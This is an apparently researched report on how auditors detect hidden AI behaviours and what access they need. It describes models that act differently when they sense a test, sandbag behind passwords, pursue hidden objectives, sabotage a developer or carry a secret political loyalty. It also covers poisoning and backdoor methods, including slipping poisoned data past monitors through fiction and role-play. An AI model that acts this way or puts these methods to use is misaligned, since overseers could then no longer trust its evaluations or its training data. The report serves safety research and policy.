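Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it notices a test can look safer than it is. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that testers should now assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box result.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo, working with OpenAI, edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often the model took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The model therefore behaved worse when it was not thinking about tests. An ordinary black-box tester could not have run this experiment because it requires editing the model's reasoning, though not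 access to its weights.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning. Anthropic used probes on Mythos Preview's activations and found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. A tester who read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo wants developers to offer outside testers the same tool.

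The problem may be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, highlights a figure in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that it regarded the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so a regulator who knows the audit is less reliable still can't tell how far to correct its results.

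Apollo's business is testing models, and it would receive the access it recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its evidence is convincing for propensities such as deception, because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being watched. The evidence applies less to tests of ability, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network. The Astra models may well have recognized that Zero Energy was a simulation, but they still had to break into the network.

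A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can tell it is being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a model may underperform if it recognises an uplift trial, and that this could explain a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results. A developer that reports no uplift therefore also needs to show that the model was trying to help.

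## Auditing experiments that vary the auditor's access

Capability tests measure what a model does when asked. A model may also have a secret, such as a hidden objective, that is hard to test for without knowing what it is. To measure how well auditors find secrets, researchers run auditing games, in which they train a model to have a secret and give the model to people or AI agents who do not know what the secret is. The researchers know the right answer, so they can score the auditors. They can also decide how much access each auditor gets.

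### The argument that queries are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for deeper access and predates most of these games. It argues that an auditor who can only query a model can't try every possible input and so has to guess which questions matter. Such an auditor can easily miss a backdoor or another failure that occurs only on unusual inputs. A developer who knows the auditor's questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

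Casper and colleagues expected other kinds of access to fill these gaps. An auditor with the weights could search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to bring out dormant abilities. Training data and internal documents would let the auditor trace a problem to its source and design better tests. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated, but their own case rested mostly on research into particular techniques, not on a comparison of auditors with different access.

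### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. If a reward model gave higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, the trained model would add chocolate to recipes whether or not the user wanted it. It would exploit every other flaw it had learned about in the same way.

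Researchers later rebuilt the model on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they instilled the objective by training the replica on synthetic documents and examples of the behaviour, and then trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The replica acquired 52 behaviours that exploit reward models, including some that nobody had trained into it directly. This suggests it had learned something more general than a set of separate behaviours.

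Four teams investigated the original model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that a person can interpret. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

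This result fits the 2024 argument, but it is weak evidence because only one team had to rely on queries. Even if access made no difference, and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this team. Access to weights and access to data also varied together, so their effects can't be separated in this game.

Shenoy and colleagues tested what access to the weights alone can add. They used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train an introspection adapter, a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own unusual behaviours. The replica's answers to 100 general questions described 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. But none of the answers mentioned trying to please reward models, so an auditor would still have had to infer that aim from the 16 behaviours.

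### Queries compared with training data

Lamerton and Roger compared auditing with query access to auditing with access to training data, but did not test access to weights. They trained small open-weight models to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently, in about 70% of test conversations. In similar conversations that did not meet this condition, they did so at most 2.5% of the time.

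The auditors used five querying techniques and collected 30 answers with each. They found nothing unless they knew which politician the model favoured, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model invents scenarios and plays the user while another grades the result, also could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

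An auditor could try every politician with every trigger on a list of candidates. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations, and the list might still lack the right trigger.

The secret was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random training examples from a set in which one in eight was poisoned. The monitor gave its highest level of concern to seven examples, five of which were poisoned. The samples are tiny, and an attacker could disguise the data better. Still, a single bad example would be enough to start an investigation, and hundreds of queries had produced no leads.

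### Models that pretend to be weak

In the hidden-objective game, a team could assume that something was wrong with the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes games at the UK AI Security Institute that removed this advantage by including honest models, so an auditor who suspected every model would lose.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models for the main game. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Its password was a two-space indentation in the description of its tools, instead of the usual four. The other three models did not underperform, but the red team made them look odd. One overused double negatives and another sometimes switched languages. The third,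 Yew, was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look larger.

A blue team of similar size first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It caught Oak, but it wrongly flagged all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Calling every model honest would have got three right. The team then had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model but reversed its correct verdict on Oak, so it ended with two out of five.

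| Method | Cedar and Oak (sandbagging) | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar's; some suspicion of Oak | Many false alarms, including Yew |
| Trying different prompts | Cedar improved less than some honest models; Oak improved by 8 points on hacking challenges | Often improved as much, for no clear reason |
| Probes for deception | High scores for Cedar on many tasks; no usable signal for Oak | False alarms, some caused by double negatives |
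| Fine-tuning on one correct answer | Brought out the full ability of both, though the team tried it on Oak's hacking challenges only after the game | One improved by 10 points on hard science questions |

The probes would have improved the blue team's score somewhat, but the team did not trust them because it saw them respond to double negatives and had no clean way to correct for this. An auditor therefore needs a way to check a white-box tool as well as permission to use it.

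Fine-tuning was the most useful method. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single correct solution written by a stronger model and looked for a jump in its score. This worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, because honest models sometimes improved too. Training also raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, although its password raised it by only 13. A regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not mind, because it needs to see the model's best performance more than it needs to know why the model did badly earlier.

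However, the method needs a correct answer to the task being tested. Training on other tasks worked against Cedar but would not work against a model that holds back as selectively as Oak. For a biological weapon, a correct worked answer would itself be dangerous, and the tester may not have one.

These results partly support the 2024 argument, since queries failed badly and both probes and fine-tuning did better. But fine-tuning, the best method, would have needed only grey-box access, because a developer can allow it without letting the auditor see the weights. The rules also favoured the probes, because they barred the red team from training its models directly against the probes.

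The games were too small to give reliable detection rates because they involved only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags to pursue its own goals.

Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on Cedar and Oak. The two models described themselves as doing something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models with other hidden behaviours. Such a report could give an auditor reason to look more closely, but false reports are too common for it to prove sandbagging.

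### When clever prompting beat white-box tools

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and no team can play twice with the same secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the humans with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it 56 models to investigate. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the model not to admit to it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and it won if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

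| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with the same help | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue. The next two tools in the table have the model write the user's next message or continue a text outside the chat format, where its training to keep quiet may have less effect. Sheshadri and colleagues class all of these as black-box because the auditor sees only text. They are grey-box by the definition used here, because a developer has to allow them and many commercial chat products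 do not.

These tools beat every white-box tool in the study. Shenoy and colleagues report a 59% success rate for their own adapter, compared with 44% for the best earlier white-box method and 53% for the best earlier tool of any kind. They describe the adapter as substantially better than all earlier tools, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for its best prompting tool, and a lead of one point would mean little.

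The adapters are still improving. *WaXup* (2026) combines the weights of different practice models to produce more training examples. This raised the average rate at which AuditBench models described their secrets by 4.7 percentage points, a 31% relative increase, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%. Most answers still did not reveal the secret.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One had learned the user's gender, another followed a coded instruction and a third gave hints about a secret word. An auditor that used prefilling discovered the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also helped, but less. No method worked well for the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly, although asking in another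 language later improved the results.

How researchers plant a secret in a model can change which auditing tool works best. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their kinds of model with too few unrelated conversations mixed in. This left unusually clear traces in the activations and made white-box tools look better than they were. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes 163 models with planted biases in clinical settings. White-box tools helped an auditor find racial biases, but steering the activations made the auditor worse at finding age biases.

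The same problem appears in *AuditBench*. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it were fairly easy to catch. The hardest group to catch had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. The agent's success rate on this group averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Clever prompting therefore lost most of its advantage on this group, and the white-box tools did no better.

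These experiments show that current white-box tools often add little, but they don't show that access to the weights adds little. An auditor with the weights can also use every prompting technique. The agent also used its tools poorly. When it had a tool for making the model continue plain text, it never used it in two-thirds of its runs, and the tool helped only once a helper model wrote the prompts. In one case, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but prefilling with the helper model reached 15 in 16. A more capable agent might get more out of the same information.

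*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find behaviours that arise naturally in training. This doubt applies to all of these games. Planting a behaviour can leave simple traces that make an audit easier, and those traces may be absent when a behaviour arises naturally.

### An audit of models close to production

Most of the games used small or older open-weight models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three copies to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. Two other models served as harmless controls.

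Petri held about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%. He did this without white-box tools, so queries can be enough when a model makes no effort to conceal its behaviour.

The automatic reports were much less useful. Their average scores and overall summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, individual transcripts contained clear sabotage and statements of intent, but the software hid this evidence by averaging over thousands of conversations. The human auditor found it by opening the transcripts with the highest scores. The averages were also harder to interpret because the harmless models in this game behaved worse than Anthropic's released models.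 The scores alone would have exposed the saboteurs if the comparison model had been well behaved.

Here Anthropic was auditing its own models, and there is less evidence from outside teams. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) mentions an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, that used Petri. Such audits can find problems in production models, but they cannot show how often auditors miss something, because nobody knows in advance what problems those models have.

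Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, a result that can be used to estimate its miss rate. The agent also found behaviours that Anthropic described when it released Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into spiritual talk, but that result can't be used to estimate a miss rate.

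### From audits to usage reports

No published experiment appears to have given auditors only usage data, so its value has to be inferred from experiments that gave them other kinds of access. An auditor who can query a model can follow up on a strange answer by asking again, changing one detail or trying a question no ordinary user would think of. Someone reading usage reports is limited to what users happened to ask, and often sees only totals or summaries. An auditor with both query access and the users' prompts could roughly reproduce the logs, but someone with only the logs couldn't find out how the model would answer new questions. Reporting should therefore reveal less about a hidden property than the weakest access in these experiments, which failed against the secret loyalty and against Cedar.

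The main exception is that deployment produces far more conversations than an audit. Suppose one conversation in ten million involves a user who triggers the secret loyalty. An audit of 2,100 conversations would almost certainly include none, unless the auditor guessed the trigger. A billion real conversations would include about 100, and at a 70% activation rate the model would encourage extreme acts in about 70 of them. A company that searched its logs for encouragement of violence might well find some of those 70. A regulator that received monthly statistics probably would not, and even the company might treat the cases as unrelated safety failures unless somebody noticed that they all favoured the same politician.

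Several of the experiments included something close to a usage record, and the results are mostly discouraging. The blue team found no clue in Cedar's transcripts, because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a weak model. Reading transcripts had worked better in the trial game, where the red team had made the sandbagging models by telling them to underperform and some of the mistakes looked deliberate. Log readers may therefore catch only the models that sandbag clumsily.

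How often a planted behaviour shows in everyday use also varies widely. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) gave ordinary chat prompts to 14 of the AuditBench models and counted the answers that visibly showed the planted behaviour. The model trained to flatter did so in more than 80% of its answers. A model trained to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback did so in about 0.01%, since few people mention that they work there. A reader would have to read about 10,000 answers to expect to see this behaviour once, and would then have to recognize that a single positive reply was part of a pattern.

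Prasanna and colleagues also found that a secretive model's ordinary answers contain traces of its planted behaviour that people cannot see. They trained a second model on each secretive model's answers and asked it about its own behaviour. With the most direct instructions, the second models admitted to the planted behaviour in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the original models. Removing every answer that showed the behaviour from the training data made no significant difference.

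A regulator with only the logs of a closed model would still need access to the model to audit it this way. The gain largely disappeared when the second model was built on a different base model from the first, and only the developer of a closed model has the right base. The main experiments also used the probabilities of alternative words, which ordinary chat logs would not normally include. Training on the text alone worked less well, and the gains were much smaller for models with the stronger training against confessing.

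White-box tools could also make logs more informative. In one test, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor a single ordinary exchange that it had not chosen, similar to one entry in a log. The auditor guessed the secret more often in most settings when it also received information from the model's activations. Whoever runs a model could add such information to its usage records, as Anthropic does with its probes.

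Usage data might be more valuable as a guide for an auditor who can also query the model. Slater and colleagues tested a version of this idea by giving AI auditors transcripts of the target model's performance on earlier tests. They know of no earlier work that did this. In all four pairings of auditor and target, the transcripts helped the auditors provoke more reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible programming tasks. In one pairing, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

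Most of this gain, however, came from a short description of the test that accompanied the transcripts. Auditors who received only the description did nearly as well. The transcripts had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours studied, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user's pressure. The transcripts also came from tests rather than from customers. Slater and colleagues still expect records of past behaviour, in the right format, to help a sufficiently capable auditor.

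The secret-loyalty experiment suggests that a useful record would have to include the name the auditors lacked. A user's complaint that a chatbot kept urging people to fight for a particular politician could supply that name.

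## Experiments on training data and hidden triggers

User complaints can reveal a hidden behaviour only if ordinary users set it off, and someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no ordinary user would type. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly builds the model so that a small change to an application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, always leads to approval. It then sells the trick to applicants. The bank tests the model on other applications and finds it accurate, because none of them contains the change.

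Usage telemetry has the same gap. Suppose a language model's trigger is a string of ten random letters and digits. There are about 3.7 × 10^15 such strings. Even if each of a billion conversations contained 1,000 random strings of that length, the chance that one of them was the trigger would be about one in 3,700. The trigger will therefore almost certainly not appear in the logs until the attacker uses it. The rule of three does not help, because it assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones, and the attacker can choose when to send one that doesn't.

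Even after the attacker acts, the evidence may be easy to miss, because the bank would see an approved loan for an odd amount. If enough of these loans went unpaid, somebody might notice the pattern in the digits, but by then the bank would have lost the money.

### What the undetectability proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results. The first applies to any classifier and concerns auditors who can only query the model. The attacker alters the model to check part of every input for a valid digital signature and, if it finds one, to replace the normal output with one the attacker chose. Digital signatures are what let a computer confirm that a software update comes from its maker. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. No efficient auditor who only queries the model can find a single input on which it differs from the clean version.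 An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

An auditor with the weights could not find a triggering input either, but might notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it. The second result applies to a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first layer of weights comes from a random number generator and stays fixed during training. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient auditor can then tell the model from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. This proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many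 dimensions, are hard to solve.

The two backdoors differ in how much a report of an attack would reveal. In the second kind, the attacker makes the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can work out the change. With the signature backdoor, a defender could collect thousands of triggered inputs and still be unable to produce a new one.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

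Nobody has proved either assumption, and in 2026 AI overturned a related one. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem that many researchers had believed to require exponential time. The algorithm takes less than exponential time but still far more than polynomial time, and it does not extend to every problem in the same class. One-way functions only have to be irreversible by polynomial-time methods, so the first result still stands.

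The lattice assumption has been called into question twice. In August 2026, the cryptographer Daniel Simon published a draft quantum algorithm that would have solved lattice problems in polynomial time. Within nine days, three researchers showed that it could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Simon posted a revised version in October, but the researchers have not withdrawn their result.

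In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that is much faster than earlier ones on some structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes cryptography more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the advantage appears only at sizes far larger than those in use. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices and that some of its other findings strengthen the case for the security of these lattices. The assumption behind the weight-access result therefore still stood at the start of December 2026. Goldwasser and colleagues also give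 a version of the result for another type of one-layer network, which depends on a separate statistical problem that the lattice results do not affect.

### How far the proofs apply to language models

The weight-access proof does not cover language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call that construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The idea behind the signature backdoor is easier to apply to language models, because whoever controls a model's weights could write a cryptographic check into them directly. Researchers have already designed backdoors of this type.

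An attacker who can only add examples to the training data is in a weaker position, as Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The attacker supplies some examples that pair the trigger with the harmful response and others that pair inputs without the trigger with a normal response. If the backdoor works, the model has learned from these examples to distinguish triggered inputs from the rest. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

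Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance level when the rule was cryptographically hard.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and access to the weights does not provide them. Kaneko notes that in practice these examples come from red-teaming, in which testers attack the model themselves, or from analysis after an incident. The result also covers only working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.

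The right check therefore depends on whom the regulator suspects. An auditor could in principle reconstruct the trigger if a supplier of training data planted the backdoor. But if the developer planted it, or an employee who controlled the weights, inspecting the finished model may never be enough, and the regulator would have to check how the model was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an outside party could supply the random numbers used in training, and the developer could prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure. They add that such proofs take far more computation than the training itself, and that the approach suits a company that only rents out computing power better than one that designs the model. Frontier developers design their own models, so the approach suits them less well.

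### How little poison is enough

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in every size of model they trained from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poison made up about 0.00016% of their training text. The main reason to think that size alone protects a model was that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of its training data, and this attack did not require that. The backdoor was a mild one that made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and today's leading models are much bigger, so the number may not be the same for them.

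It also shows how hard the poison would be to find by sampling. The largest training set contained about 260 billion tokens. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million was poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would need to read about three million for a 95% chance. Detection was much easier for Lamerton and Roger's monitor, because one in eight of their examples was poisoned.

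A classifier could read all 260 million documents. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, staff would have to sort through 260,000 false alarms. A large company using AI reviewers could still manage this, provided the poison looks different from ordinary text.

### Data that looks harmless

Training data that passes on a trait can look like ordinary data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A misaligned model, meaning one that gives harmful or hostile answers its developer did not intend, could also pass on this tendency through numbers. The effect depends on the two models sharing the same starting point.

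Neither a person nor a classifier could have detected the preference for owls by reading the numbers. A record of where the data came from would have been more useful, because an auditor who knew that a misaligned model had written the lists, and that the new model was built from the same base model, would have had good reason to reject them.

An attacker can also search for data that a particular filter will miss. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude test examples against the monitor as it worked. The researchers asked Claude for training examples that would make a small experimental model misaligned without alerting a monitor like the ones Anthropic relies on in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in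 fiction and role-play.

If a monitor stopped 99% of attempts, and each attempt was independent, someone with 500 tries would have a more than 99% chance of getting through at least once. Outsiders could not normally practise on the monitor, and Anthropic uses other defences too. A regulator should still be wary of a developer's assurance that its data passed screening, especially if the people or models that wrote the data could also run the screen.

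Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, which is a problem for data inspection. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-8B write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but each request for one mentioned a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, a copy fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

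Longer training does not explain this. The same 5,000 lists produced no German answers even after as many training steps as the largest mixture, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones raised the rate to at most 4%. Three other experiments showed the same pattern:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
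| Number lists from a model told to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names that have gone out of use | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on a stated test | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits with a white patch, mislabeled as 7 | Labels other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment result is the most relevant to safety and also the smallest. An untrained model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, so the mixture added around nine percentage points. But both training sets had 970 examples, so the mixture did more harm with a fifth as much poisoned data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that such rates depend on the data, the model and the training setup, so the figure does not predict what would happen in a frontier model.

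Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the training data does not separate their links to German. The model tends to link German to the task, so the habit does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without German, which leads the model to link German to the name instead. Clean data on unrelated subjects did not have this effect, and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary.

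Suppose a developer buys data from two suppliers, and an auditor tests each set by training a small model on it. Both models could behave well even if a model trained on the combined data would have a backdoor. The auditor would have to test the combined data, and even then would see nothing unusual unless a prompt included the backdoor's trigger, the name "Michael".

### Combining data, weights and behaviour

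An auditor may be able to find a hidden trigger in the training data, along with evidence of who supplied it, before anybody has used the model, which is impossible with reports of use. Access to the data helped three teams find the hidden objective in the game described earlier. But an auditor who has only the data may not know which examples matter or how they will affect the model.

Access to a model's weights can make up for some of the missing examples of triggered inputs. Trigger inversion methods search a model's internals for inputs likely to set off a backdoor. For one type of trigger, Kaneko found that the output of an existing inversion method could replace real examples, so the defender could reconstruct the trigger's rule without waiting for an attack. This worked for triggers of up to moderate complexity and needed more examples as the rule grew more complicated.

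Auditors can also use a model's weights to decide where to look in its training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that when a model is fine-tuned on a narrow subject, simple tools can identify the subject from changes in the model's activations. An auditor who found traces of an unexpected subject could search the data for it. The traces would probably be much fainter if only 250 documents among hundreds of millions were poisoned, because training on such a mixture is far from narrow fine-tuning.

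An auditor can start from a model's behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether harmful answers can be traced to the training examples behind them by comparing how each would change the model's weights. This tracing requires the model, the data and at least one harmful answer. An incident report or a saved conversation could provide the answer, and would also give the defender in Kaneko's theorem a first example of the trigger. One triggered conversation is more useful for finding a backdoor than a million ordinary ones, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may destroy its best evidence.

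Combined access therefore works better than any single kind of access, at least against poisoned data. It is hard to say how much better it would work for frontier models, because Kaneko's models were small and he had planted the backdoors himself. The second proof by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that weights and data together can fail to reveal a backdoor when the attacker controls the training process.

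### The EU's public summary of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, for which the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Developers give the size of the data in broad bands and name the main public datasets. They state whether they used licensed data, data from their own users or synthetic data written by other models. For text collected from the web, they list the domains that supplied the most content, which for large companies means the top 10%. They also describe how they respected copyright and removed illegal material. The summary is meant largely to help copyright holders find out whether a developer is likely to have used their work.

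The summary would not have exposed any of the poison in these experiments. If somebody published 250 poisoned pages on a small website, the site would probably fall outside the top 10%. If they used a large platform, the summary would list the platform but none of the pages. Lists of numbers like those in Cloud and colleagues' experiment would count as synthetic data, and the developer might name the model that wrote them but not the instructions it received. The summary also does not show which examples a developer mixed together or in what proportions, and that mix determined whether the poison worked in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Even the highest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose might not include the examples themselves.

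The summary's one use here is to help a regulator warn developers. If researchers discovered that a popular public dataset had been poisoned, the regulator could look up which developers had listed it. Somebody would then have to test each model to find out whether the poisoning had worked.

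## Legal powers of access and the case for and against them

A regulator could test every model trained on a poisoned dataset only with the developers' consent or a legal right of access to their models. In December 2026, the European Commission had such a right. The UK relied on developers' consent, and California relied on developers to disclose information. Congress was considering three proposals that would let the federal government evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

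### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes the powers the Commission has had since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91 of the AI Act). It can evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and demand access to do so (Article 92). It can also order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving a misleading answer.

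Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Its power over a model that the developer never intends to release is less certain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act does not specify whether internal use is in scope.

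The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers, most of them not already in informal contact with the office. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning the two companies about safety incidents. The leading developers may be cooperating partly because they know a formal demand could follow. Nobody knows how quickly the Commission could enforce Article 92 against a developer that refused.

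Signatories to the EU's code of practice promise "appropriate" access to outside evaluators who test models for the developer. This can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" methods, but the code does not say when each is necessary. Because best practice depends on what companies already do, they could set a low standard by giving evaluators only a week of queries. Charnock and colleagues match the three terms to three access levels of their own and suggest when each level might be suitable: AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large gain in capability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the results.

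### Consent in the UK, disclosure in California

The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory right to test a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on November 18, lists this among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Others are that incident reports are not mandatory and that there are no powers to halt deployment. The committee says voluntary cooperation has made the institute's work possible but does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

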